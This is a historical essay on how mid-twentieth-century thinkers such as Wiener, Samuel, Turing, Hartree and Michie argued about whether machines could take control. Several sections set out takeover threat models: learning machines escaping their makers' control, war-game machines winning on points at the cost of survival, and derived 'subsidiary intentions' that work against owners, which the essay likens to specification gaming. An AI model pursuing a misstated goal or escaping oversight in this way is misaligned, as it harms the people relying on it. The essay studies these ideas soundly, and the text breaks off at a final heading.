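# How engineers, military analysts and cyberneticists reasoned about machine takeover, 1945 to 1980

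## Who argued, about which machines, and what takeover meant

Between 1945 and 1980, engineers, mathematicians and military analysts, most of them in the United States and Britain, built the first electronic computers and worked out how to use them. Many of them also argued about whether the machines could escape human control. A few thought the danger was urgent, while others thought the idea was confused, or reasonable but much too early to discuss. Takeover meant that humans would lose control of important affairs to machines, but the people who feared it had at least three different events in mind.

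Engineers, military analysts and cyberneticists had little evidence about machine takeover. No computer of the period could have run a city, let alone a country, so both those who worried about takeover and those who didn't reasoned from analogy and from the behaviour of much simpler devices. Their choice of analogies had a lot to do with where they worked and which machines they used.

### The people and who paid them

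The computer builders came first. In 1945 a team at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer. The Army paid for it to produce ballistics tables, but its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Companies soon joined in, IBM above all, but their engineers usually had close ties to the government. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) estimates that the federal government funded roughly three-quarters of the whole computer field before 1960. According to Douglas Noble, the Air Force supplied over half of IBM's income from electronic data processing in the 1950s.

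The cyberneticists started instead by asking how animals and machines steer themselves toward a goal. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, named their subject in 1948 and explained it to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings* as a science of control and communication. At conferences sponsored by the Macy Foundation from 1946 to 1953, the cyberneticists debated how far brains resembled computers and how a machine might learn.

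Military analysts were based at RAND, a research corporation in California that the Air Force and Douglas Aircraft started in 1946 as a joint project to study intercontinental war. RAND also employed hundreds of programmers, who wrote much of the software for the SAGE air-defence system. The British group was a small circle of former codebreakers from Bletchley Park, the country's wartime cipher centre. It included the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Donald Michie, who became a geneticist before he turned to machine intelligence. They stayed in touch. When Turing (1951) spoke about thinking machines on BBC radio, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the regular panel included two former Bletchley colleagues, Max Newman and Peter Hilton. The youngest group took its name from "artificial intelligence", a term John McCarthy coined in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop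 at Dartmouth College.

John von Neumann is hard to place in just one of these groups. In early 1945 he wrote the first description of the modern computer's basic layout. In the same months, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, he was talking extensively with people who held that organisms and machines were essentially equivalent. He called the parts of his planned computer "organs" and its switching elements "neurons". The Navy helped pay for the computer he then built at Princeton, and Los Alamos built its own machine to the same design for work on nuclear weapons.

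Herbert Simon is nearly as hard to classify. He first learned about computers from *Giant Brains*, a popular book by the insurance executive Edmund Berkeley, and from a mail-order logic kit. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw he created the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind* (2012) devotes a chapter to the three men's work at RAND. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, took over as the main funder of AI research. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office, funded work at MIT and Stanford, according to Defense Media Network. He also sought out researchers to fund. In an oral history by Feigenbaum and Aspray, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum recalled Licklider coming to Berkeley to propose a defence-funded project there.

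The British circle was even more closely knit. In 1972 Michie, by then head of a machine intelligence department in Edinburgh, gathered ten men at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their research. Powell (2023) examined the meeting's archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Michie's reading list included a paper by Good, his closest friend at Bletchley. The only man on the panel from outside the field was a banker. The villa's director complained afterwards that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

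Researchers who shared funders still held different opinions. Wiener worked intensely on anti-aircraft fire during the war, but afterwards, according to an essay that Schultz (1999) circulated, he refused to do any more military research. The groups also did not always listen to one another. The Open University's *Symbolic AI and Cybernetics* contrasts the cyberneticists' interest in feedback and purposeful activity with the AI researchers' interest in symbols, rules and abstract thought. The two camps also competed for grants, and cybernetics lost. The text includes a personal recollection of AI colleagues in the mid-1980s dismissing the older field with a shrug. Wiener probably had fewer readers as a result among the people whose programs his warnings concerned.

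### What the machines could do

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out one after another. Turing (1950) gave an example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. On reading the digits 6809430217, a machine might add the number in position 6809 of its memory to the number in position 4302 and put the sum back in position 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. Everything a computer does consists of long runs of such steps, so it is easy to see why many engineers felt sure that a machine could do only what its programmers told it to do.

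Computers around 1950 calculated quickly, but preparing and maintaining them was slow. ENIAC had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes and lost one every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC*. A practised crew could fix the fault in 15 minutes, but setting up a new problem took days of plugging in wires and turning switches. In 1950 the National Bureau of Standards dedicated SEAC, the first working American computer to store its program in memory, so a new problem needed new instructions but no rewiring.

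By 1960 the computer was a dependable tool. MIT's Whirlwind, which could respond to events as they happened, had run since 1953 on a memory of small magnetic rings with an access time of nine microseconds, fast enough for over 100,000 look-ups a second. Engineers were replacing tubes with transistors. The Air Force installed computers in pairs, with one on standby, where a breakdown would have been intolerable. Programmers could use the language FORTRAN instead of writing strings of digits like Turing's.

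Two further ideas made these machines seem more than fast calculators. One was feedback, which means correcting an action while it is under way by observing its results. Wiener's example, quoted in Porcino (2025), *Cybernetics*, was a ship's steering engine. The helmsman sets the rudder's intended position with the wheel, and the engine pushes the rudder while a linkage keeps comparing its actual position with the intended one. The engine stops when the two match. Nobody has to calculate in advance how hard to push, and if a wave knocks the rudder aside, the engine moves it back. Such a device pursues a goal in a mechanical sense, without needing a mind.

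The other idea was the learning machine, which changes how it makes decisions based on past results. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known example, a program that played checkers. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, describes how it and similar chess programs chose their moves. The program looks as many moves ahead as it can and gives each position it reaches there a rough score. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest, to find a value for each move now available. Samuel added ways to store earlier results and reuse them, so that play improved with experience. The program eventually played like a good county player, far better than Samuel. One of the main disputes of the period was whether it was still doing only what he had told it to do.

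Michie's examples of what machines could do in the early 1970s included a program that outdid post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound, another that answered NASA scientists' questions about Moon rocks in English, and a Stanford robot that could assemble a water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws without vision. He also acknowledged that many well-financed machine translation projects had failed, and that generalising from examples, which he thought central to intelligence, was the ability researchers understood least. He pointed out that guiding a spacecraft to the Moon and back was far easier for a computer than going down to the tobacconist's, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

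People who worried about takeover always based their case on how they expected machines to develop. The machines they could observe in 1950 broke down every other day, and even in 1973 machines could not run an errand.

### Butler's "Erewhon"

They had a shared text for that kind of argument, written before any of them was born. Samuel Butler, an English writer, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* while working in New Zealand, and in 1863 he published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper suggesting that people were creating their own successors. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, follow the idea into his 1872 novel *Erewhon* and also find it in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the Czech play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", and the American science fiction magazines. An engineer in 1950 who had never read Butler could easily have met the argument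 in one of those magazines.

The traveller who narrates *Erewhon* finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do it. *The Book of the Machines* locates the danger in the speed at which machines are changing, which no living species can match, rather than in any existing machine. To the objection that machines exist only to serve and will always remain inferior, it replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It argues that humans already depend on machines, since the human race would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make one.

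Butler also gave the other side some good arguments in *The Book of the Machines*. Some Erewhonians expect machines to treat people kindly and feed them well, as people do their dogs and horses, and ask whether it is wise to worry about something at least ten thousand years away. A rival author holds that machines are merely extra limbs, a view Butler had put forward in 1865. The treatise against machines wins the debate, and its author demands the destruction of every mechanical improvement of the previous three hundred years. But the book is a satire and its narrator explicitly declines to believe the theory, so those who later cited it as a prophecy were selecting one of several views it presents.

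### Three events under one word

Turing was among those who cited *Erewhon*. In his 1951 talk he said that once machines could think, and could sharpen their wits on one another, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in the novel. This is takeover by superior intellect, in which machines outthink people and end up ruling them. It requires abilities that no computer of the time had. It also requires some agreement on what thinking is, and the standard kept changing. Berkeley had called a device with two light bulbs and a few relays a thinking machine. The AI researchers reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program, and Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM that once computers played excellent chess, people concluded that chess did not need intelligence after all.

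A machine that starts a war by itself, by contrast, needs no real intelligence. It needs only a sensor that can give a false reading and a connection to weapons that leaves no time for a person to intervene. Norbert Wiener partly addressed this danger in 1960, when he wrote about machines trained on war games whose rules for victory did not match what their country wanted.

The remaining fear was dependence, which could arise without any malfunction. Michie described how city networks for telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banking might merge through ordinary engineering and later acquire the power to plan and decide. City dwellers could then come to rely on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. He suggested that programs be audited and that other programs be written to interpret them, though neither measure would do much about a false missile warning.

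Contemporaries often treated these fears as one. The risks recorded at Lake Como, which Powell reproduces, include the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, city networks that disregard human values, and computer aids for "political megalomaniacs". Michie's 1972 poll asked about "takeover" as a single risk. As a result, an answer to one fear sounded like an answer to all of them. But proof that no computer will ever outthink a general does not rule out a computer mistaking the rising moon for an attack. Even a strict rule that a person must press the button does not help a city that can no longer work without its machines.

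### What counts as having been right

Later recollections are a poor guide to who foresaw what. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that AI insiders wrote most of the field's histories, and even outsiders make mistakes. One published account says McCarthy refused to join the Lake Como meeting because it was too soon to speculate, but Powell found in the archives that he attended and said there that it was too soon.

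A forecast can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Berkeley expected computers to translate languages and recognise speech, and they do. He also expected them to match the human brain quickly, which they did not. His reason was that a brain and a bank of switches differ in complexity but not in essence. Von Neumann rejected that claim in his last, unfinished lectures because real neurons mix on-off signals with continuous ones. Berkeley therefore gets credit for the conclusion but very little for the argument. Similarly, Powell notes that several of the Lake Como group's fears came true, including cut-throat international competition and programs that nobody can explain, but through neural networks, a method the group had not considered.

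An argument can be sound even when the date attached to it is badly wrong. Butler's treatise rests on the observation that machines improve far faster than bodies or brains, which has held up very well. But the Erewhonians who reassured each other put the danger at least ten thousand years away, and machines were translating languages and proving theorems within about 150 years of the novel. That error doesn't undermine the reasoning about speed, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the date to decide when to start worrying.

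## Wiener's warning about obedient machines

Butler could argue only from the speed at which machines were improving, but Norbert Wiener could point to a working machine. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal, Science, printed a version on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took this to mean that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it is doing, and Wiener complained that they had dismissed Butler's prediction on that basis.

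Wiener mostly argued that a machine can ruin its owner by doing exactly what the owner asked, not that machines would one day rebel.

### The argument of 1960

Wiener wandered through Nelson's naval tactics, chess openings and Bertrand Russell's logic, but his main argument comes down to four steps:

1. Machines can show originality. A machine that learns from its results can arrive at strategies its designer did not foresee.
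2. Machines act faster than people can understand them. By the time someone has worked out what a machine is doing, it may have finished.
3. Control needs information as well as a switch. An operator who can't tell that something is going wrong has no reason to turn the machine off.
4. A machine may therefore carry out a wrongly stated purpose before anyone can stop it. People who start such a machine need to be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

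Wiener conceded that, in principle, people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he worried that they might understand it too late to act. A driver may know how to brake and still hit a wall, because the car reaches it before he has seen the danger and reacted.

Wiener illustrated the need for information with the disease locomotor ataxia. A patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because his muscles and tendons no longer signal his position. Wiener thought this could be as great a loss as paralysis. A ship's steering engine also fails if the linkage that transmits the rudder's position breaks, even when the engine itself is sound. Similarly, an operator with an off switch still needs information to know when to use it.

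Wiener's most ordinary example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It fills his warehouses with bottles he can't sell, and he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but the owner wanted profit and specified output, which had always been a good enough stand-in for it.

Wiener found the same pattern in folk tales, where magic tends to grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

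Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to press the nuclear button. He thought simpler automata, which did not learn, were probably already at work in this field. But a learning machine needs experience, and enough experience of nuclear war to train one would probably leave nobody alive to use it. Its makers would have to train it on war games, as armies train their officers, and a war game needs a rule for who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

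Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener held that no slave can be completely both. He reasoned that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up running his master's affairs. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the machine dominance that Butler had foreseen came nearer.

Wiener's example of the Greek and the Roman fits badly with his others. The bottle factory does harm because it has no aim except the one its owner gave it, whereas the Greek had aims of his own, and Wiener never explained how a machine would acquire any. On a more charitable reading, the Roman loses control simply because he can't check advice that is better than his own judgment. That could happen even with a machine that had no wishes, but it is closer to dependence than to disobedience.

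### How the checkers program learned

Wiener relied on Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM as evidence that machines could be original. Checkers suited the purpose because, unlike tic-tac-toe, it could not be played by listing every possibility. Samuel (1959) estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a full search would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries, even at three choices every billionth of a second. The program therefore had to evaluate positions without working out how the game would end.

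Samuel's program scored each position with a weighted sum. Samuel listed 38 features of a position that seemed related to winning, such as how freely each side could move, and the program used 16 at a time. It gave each feature a number, positive if the feature favoured the machine and negative if it favoured the opponent, multiplied each number by a weight, and added the results. It always included a separate term for the advantage in pieces.

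The program also looked ahead, normally at least three moves and sometimes as many as 20 when captures were pending, and worked back from the scores of the positions it reached. This gave it two estimates of how the game stood, one from quickly scoring the current board and one from looking ahead. If the two disagreed, Samuel trusted the look-ahead, since more of the game had played out in it. He called the difference delta and used it to correct the weights.

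This example of one correction uses invented numbers and only two features. The program is slightly ahead in mobility (+1) and well behind in control of the centre (−3). The weights are 8 and 2, so the quick score is 8 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = +2. At its next turn, the program looks ahead from the new position and gets +9. Delta is 9 − 2 = +7, which means that the earlier position was probably better than it looked. The positive value for mobility agreed with this correction, but the negative value for the centre did not.

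Samuel's program based its weights on a running figure for each feature instead of changing them immediately. The figure lay between −1 and +1 and measured how consistently the feature's sign had matched the sign of delta. For a feature fairly new to the score, a match moved the figure one-sixteenth of the way towards +1, and a mismatch moved it one-sixteenth of the way towards −1. The program gave the feature with the highest figure the maximum weight, here 8. If that figure was at least *n* times another feature's figure, but less than *n* + 1 times, the other feature got the maximum weight divided by 2^*n*.

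| Feature | Value in the position | Running figure, before and after | Weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +1 | 0.50, then 0.53 | 8, then 8 |
| Control of the centre | −3 | 0.25, then 0.17 | 2, then 1 |

At first, mobility's figure was twice the centre's, so the centre's weight was 8 ÷ 2² = 2. After the correction, mobility's figure is about 3.1 times the centre's, and the centre's weight falls to 8 ÷ 2³ = 1. The program made this change without being told that it had been overrating the centre. The same position would now score 8 − 3 = +5, which is closer to the look-ahead score of +9.

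To get enough practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha corrected its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. In the first series of 28 games that Samuel reported, Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven and then improved. Some fairly good amateurs who tried the program about two-thirds of the way through called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. It was also erratic. Bad moves by an opponent often fooled it, since a blunder also produces a positive delta, and after 28 games it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

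Samuel's main claim was that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours. Samuel was no expert, so outplaying him was a low standard. Wiener acknowledged in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that Samuel was able to beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice.

Samuel himself set the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, instead of leaving the program to learn it. If a programmer reversed the sign of that rule, he remarked, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away. Wiener did not use this remark in 1960, but it supports his warning better than the bottle factory example does, because a single wrong sign makes the machine more and more skilful at pursuing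 the wrong goal.

### From factories to genies

In the late 1940s Wiener worried mainly about what employers and governments would do with machines. When he called the dominance of machines that Butler had imagined an immediate and "non-metaphorical problem" in *Cybernetics* (1948), he was writing about factories without workers and the mechanical slaves that would run them. The passage appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. Wiener also feared that the new science would concentrate power, and in 1947 he saw only a "very slight hope" that the good it did would outweigh this.

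In his popular book of 1950, Wiener warned first about unemployment. According to the extracts in Language Log's *AI panics*, he described the automatic machine as the economic equivalent of slave labour and predicted a slump that would make the 1930s look like a joke. He thought the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that his speech at a dinner for business managers in about 1951 included a "standard warning" about automatic factories arriving too quickly.

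When he was least alarmed, Wiener denied that machines had purposes of their own. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted him as writing in 1952 that their dangers were merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener thought then that computers would remain far below the brain in organisation and complexity.

Wiener described the problem of literal obedience as early as 1949, in an essay for the New York Times that the paper never ran. According to *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013), the Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, and the paper then wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and gave up. A researcher found the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012. Most of it concerns factories, but near the end Wiener wrote that machines would do what people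 asked of them and not what people ought to have asked. He referred to the story of the monkey's paw, and added that with learning machines "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance".

Wiener had the main idea in 1949, eleven years before his article in Science, but he gave it more weight in 1960, probably in large part because of Samuel's program. In 1949 a learning machine was still a possibility that Wiener could describe in a sentence. Samuel finished his first learning version in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. By 1960 Wiener was no longer willing to say at exactly what level the brain was superior, although he still expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

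Wiener stated the danger most fully in *God and Golem, Inc.*, named after the clay servant that a rabbi brought to life in Prague legend. In 1960 he had said that a badly scored war game might lead to a country's destruction. He now argued that a machine set to win will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory. He considered this remedy demanding. People normally get what they want by checking their progress and changing course, but someone who builds the whole process into a machine and can't inspect it until the end has to foresee every step.

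The book also considers the fail-safe device, an engineer's obvious answer. A designer can make a pump empty itself rather than burst when it breaks down, for example. Wiener approved of such devices for dangers that engineers already understood, but he thought them very little use against a danger nobody had recognised, because such dangers "do not bear a label on their face".

Wiener proposed keeping a person inside the learning process. Linguists had no set of rules for what makes a translation good, so a translating machine had no reliable standard for scoring its own work. Wiener suggested that an expert translator correct it, as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's work, and he wanted doctors to have a similar part in mechanical diagnosis. This avoids much of the difficulty of stating a purpose, since the expert can recognise a bad result without having defined one beforehand. But it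 requires an expert, and Wiener pointed out that there were no experts in atomic war, the case that worried him most.

In February 1964, a month before he died, Wiener gave an interview that U.S. News & World Report printed as *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Asked whether machines might come to learn more than people, he said they certainly would not for a long time, if ever. But he saw a definite danger of machines getting the upper hand, and he blamed it on people too lazy or too timid to make their own decisions. He said that letting a machine become smarter than people would be suicide rather than assassination.

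### Which steps need learning and which need only speed

The claim about originality is the only one of the four that needs a learning machine and the only one that Samuel's program supports, though only narrowly. Samuel supplied the list of features and reported that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. The program itself learned only which features to use and how much each should count. Wiener granted that the program's repertory was rigid but said that people who played against it found it original.

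Wiener went further and wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That doesn't follow from losing a game. Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves, but he could still halt it, restore an earlier set of weights or change its settings by hand. The program took about 30 seconds over a move, so he had plenty of time to step in. Samuel published a refutation of Wiener's article later in 1960. Wiener's argument can still hold without the claim if a machine's makers can't foresee what it will do and, for some separate reason, can't intervene.

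That reason is speed, and a machine can be fast without learning anything. A fixed program that connects a radar to a missile is enough. Learning makes the problem worse in one respect, because a designer can take his time studying a fixed program's rules before it runs, but a program that rewrites its own weights may no longer follow the rules he studied.

The failure in Wiener's bottle factory example depends on neither learning nor speed. Six months is ample time to notice a warehouse filling up, and the owner only needs someone to count the bottles. A human foreman with a production quota could bankrupt him in the same way. The example is therefore a poor illustration of what is new about computers, but it shows that a mistake about purpose depends little on clever machinery. The failure in the war game requires three things together, namely learning that finds a policy nobody had thought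 of, a faulty rule for victory, and action too fast to take back. It is the closest of Wiener's examples to what researchers now call specification gaming.

Wiener had no example of a real machine carrying out a badly stated purpose with serious results. He had folk tales, which show that people have long feared careless wishes but are not evidence about computers. His reasoning holds up without them. Samuel's program chose whichever move led to the best score, so anything Samuel left out of the score could not affect the choice. The same is true of any machine that works this way. It is less clear how often such omissions matter, and whether someone will notice them in time. Wiener therefore limited his warning to machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started".

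Wiener was less careful about chess. In 1960 he wrote that chess machines could "most certainly" play a respectable amateur game, and he passed on his friends' forecast that they would reach master level in 10 to 25 years, without vouching for it. By 1964 he called the same machines "comparatively poor things" that very seldom played as well as a competent amateur, though he kept the forecast.

Wiener was also too hopeful about checkers. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he thought that Samuel's program might begin to approach master level with some work on its endings. Samuel reported in his second paper on the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still couldn't outplay the masters. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that even weaker players had found its blind spots and could lead it into positions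 where it played very badly. Meanwhile, many researchers had got the impression that checkers was a finished problem. They moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. A program of world-champion strength, Chinook, came only after 1989, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). It relied on fast search and a huge store of endings rather than on Samuel's kind of learning.

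## The reply that machines do only what they are told

Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared. He argued that a machine can do only what people have told it to do, so nobody needs to fear that it will turn on them. British newspapers had printed the same argument in 1946, during a dispute over what to call a computer.

### The quarrel over the "electronic brain"

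On 31 October 1946 Admiral Lord Mountbatten, who had commanded the Allied forces in South East Asia, spoke at a dinner for about 450 radio engineers and guests at the Savoy Hotel in London. He announced that engineers now thought they could build an "Electronic Brain". The BBC broadcast the speech live, and the British Institution of Radio Engineers printed it in its journal with an account of the dinner, *On Coming of Age* (1946).

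The device Mountbatten described was fairly modest. He compared it with the part of the human brain that keeps a person breathing and balanced without conscious thought. It would receive reports on the machinery it controlled and keep that machinery in line with general directions from people, and "even at a distance it will obey its orders". But he also said that designers were working on machines that would exercise choice and judgment, one of which might play a rather mediocre game of chess. He predicted a "revolution of the mind" and warned of disaster if people were as unready for it as they had been for the industrial revolution.

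The phrase reached New Zealand four days later, when the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, reported the speech in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). The same newspaper had printed Butler's letter in 1863.

Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge who was helping to build a computer there, thought the phrase "electronic brain" would mislead people. The Times printed his protest on 7 November, under a headline that called the term misleading. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes Hartree's main claim, that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" and depend on their operators for those instructions.

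On the same day the Daily Telegraph reported interviews with Hartree and with Turing, who was designing a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. Turing thought that in perhaps 30 years people would be able to question the machine as easily as they questioned one another. Hartree replied that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator. He added, as Gonçalves recounts in *Can machines think?*, that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Hartree evidently objected on political as well as technical grounds, because he thought that talk of thinking machines belittled human thought.

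In a BBC talk that December, which Jones (2016) describes in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Hartree explained that a computer could test whether an intermediate result was, for example, bigger than another number, and choose its next step accordingly. He was willing to call this "a limited amount of judgement", but he denied that the machine was thinking for itself, because the programmer had to work out every possible course beforehand. In 1951 he told listeners that it carried out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", even when those instructions modified other instructions.

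### Lovelace's sentence and Turing's reply

Hartree discovered after his protest that Ada Lovelace had made the same point a century before. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. According to *An Enchantress of Number?*, her entire scholarly output was one paper, published in 1843. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree quoted her in a book in 1949, and seems to have been the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge her work. Turing took up the quotation as "Lady Lovelace's objection".

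Hartree and Lovelace therefore reached the same view independently. That counts in its favour, because both had studied how to instruct such a machine and knew how detailed the instructions had to be. But Lovelace was describing a machine that nobody had built, and Hartree limited his claim to the machines built or planned at the time. In the 1949 book he wrote that engineers might yet construct equipment that could learn and "think for itself", and he called the question of whether this was possible stimulating and exciting.

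Turing had already answered Hartree in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He accepted the premise that machines do only what they are told, since a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. He also agreed that people had so far used computers as slaves, on jobs they had thought out in detail and fully understood. But he asked whether people always had to use them that way. If a machine could alter its own instructions, it could learn from experience, and its user might no longer understand what it was doing.

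Gonçalves found no mention of learning in Turing's work on machine intelligence before November 1946, and suggests that Hartree's objection helped turn him towards it. The evidence is mainly the timing, but if Gonçalves is right, an argument meant to reassure the public encouraged work on learning machines, about which it is least reassuring. Gonçalves also notes, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, that Hartree looked forward to using computers in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, and Turing to using them in biology and the study of thought. A physicist solving an equation wants a machine that does exactly what it is told, as Hartree described, but someone trying to imitate a brain needs one that can go beyond its first instructions.

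### Why so many engineers believed it

According to the obedience argument, a computer carries out each instruction as written, and every instruction either came from a person or follows from rules that a person wrote. The machine wants nothing for itself, so it has no motive to rebel. If it does something harmful, someone wrote the wrong thing or left something out.

People who worked with computers had practical grounds for saying that machines do only what they are told. A programmer who got a wildly wrong answer could run the same program on the same data, get the same answer again and follow the steps until he found his own mistake. Programmers did this all the time and never found that the machine had departed from its instructions. With this argument, they could also hold the right people responsible. An official who blamed the computer for a wrong bill was hiding a person's error,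 and anyone who took talk of electronic brains literally might have accepted the excuse.

Some defenders of this reply claimed more than they could show. In a BBC talk in June 1950, the physicist Donald MacKay explained how computers stored numbers and carried out elementary operations, and concluded that a computer's opinions "are not its own". Jones objects that nobody knew whether a similar account of the brain's basic processes would make human thought look any less mechanical. A second talk by MacKay raises another difficulty for the reply. He imagined a machine with electrical gates that opened partly at random. Such a machine would follow its design, but its designer could state only how it would probably react.

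Computer companies had a commercial reason to like the argument, since customers who feared a machine might not buy it. AI researchers later said that IBM had instructed its salesmen to say that computers did only what people told them. Such stories are weak evidence of a company policy, and a reply that Samuel signed in his own name does not establish one either. Salesmanship also cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet computer engineer Sergei Lebedev used the same sentence and had no customers to reassure.

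In 1960 Paul Armer, who headed computing at RAND, listed the usual dismissals of intelligent machines, including the "obedient slave" argument that machines do only what they are told. Armer wanted people to take the research seriously, but he admitted that he had once made such denials himself. The argument was easy to make because it is true of every step a programmer checks, and it could end awkward conversations with nervous visitors. It was still in use decades later, when Mark Halpern, in The American Scholar, took Lovelace's words as a heading and argued that computers are valuable precisely because they can't think and instead preserve people's thoughts in a form that a machine can execute.

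### Samuel's refutation

Samuel extended Hartree's claim about the machines of the 1940s to any machine that people might build. He had himself written the learning program that Wiener used as evidence. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply.

Samuel began by denying that a machine is a genie, works by magic or possesses a will. His checkers program plainly had no wish to win as a child does. Wiener had invited the reply by comparing machines with clever slaves, but his main argument didn't need the claim that Samuel refuted. In Wiener's examples, a bottle factory ruins its owner without wanting anything, and so does a war-gaming machine with the wrong rule for victory.

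Samuel then restated the proposition that Wiener had set out to attack, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", allowing an exception only for an infrequent malfunction. The exception hardly matters for a checkers program, which can at worst lose a game, but it could matter more than the rule for a machine that controls weapons. The proposition is also vague about what counts as "put in". Samuel supplied a list of features and a method for adjusting their weights, and the program produced weights that he had not chosen. He had put those weights in only if everything that followed from his method counts as put in.

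Samuel then argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He expected programs that would change their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines, but he held that a machine could do none of this until someone had instructed it how to proceed.

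Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Several of his colleagues accepted the second view. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, because genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterward. Turing had asked in 1950 how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. If intentions must originate within oneself, people may not have any either. The choice Samuel posed also does not settle whether machines are safe, since one could resolve the question of free will without learning whether a particular machine would do what its owner needed.

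### What "subsidiary intentions" concedes

Samuel admitted that a machine can come to pursue aims that nobody gave it directly, which he called "subsidiary intentions". He thought this harmless because the machine derives these aims from the programmer's own, by rules the programmer wrote. But an aim derived this way can still conflict with what the programmer wanted.

Suppose that a firm tells a program to keep its warehouse costs low, and adds a rule that the program should adopt any intermediate target that has lowered costs in the past. The program finds that costs fell in weeks when the firm accepted few orders, so it starts turning orders away. Nobody gave it that target, which it derived from the main aim by following the rule, just as Samuel described, but the owner would still be horrified by the result.

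Samuel's description fits the disaster as well as it fits success, so it gives no reason to expect either. To be reassured by it, he would have had to assume that rules good enough to produce useful subsidiary aims would not also produce harmful ones. He had some grounds for assuming this in checkers, where winning is easy to define and a bad intermediate aim soon leads to lost games, but few other purposes are as easy to state and check.

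The concession also does not answer Wiener's worry that people may understand a machine too late. If a program derives aims while it runs, an engineer who has read all its instructions must still work out which aims it will derive from data he may not have seen.

### The dispute reaches business readers

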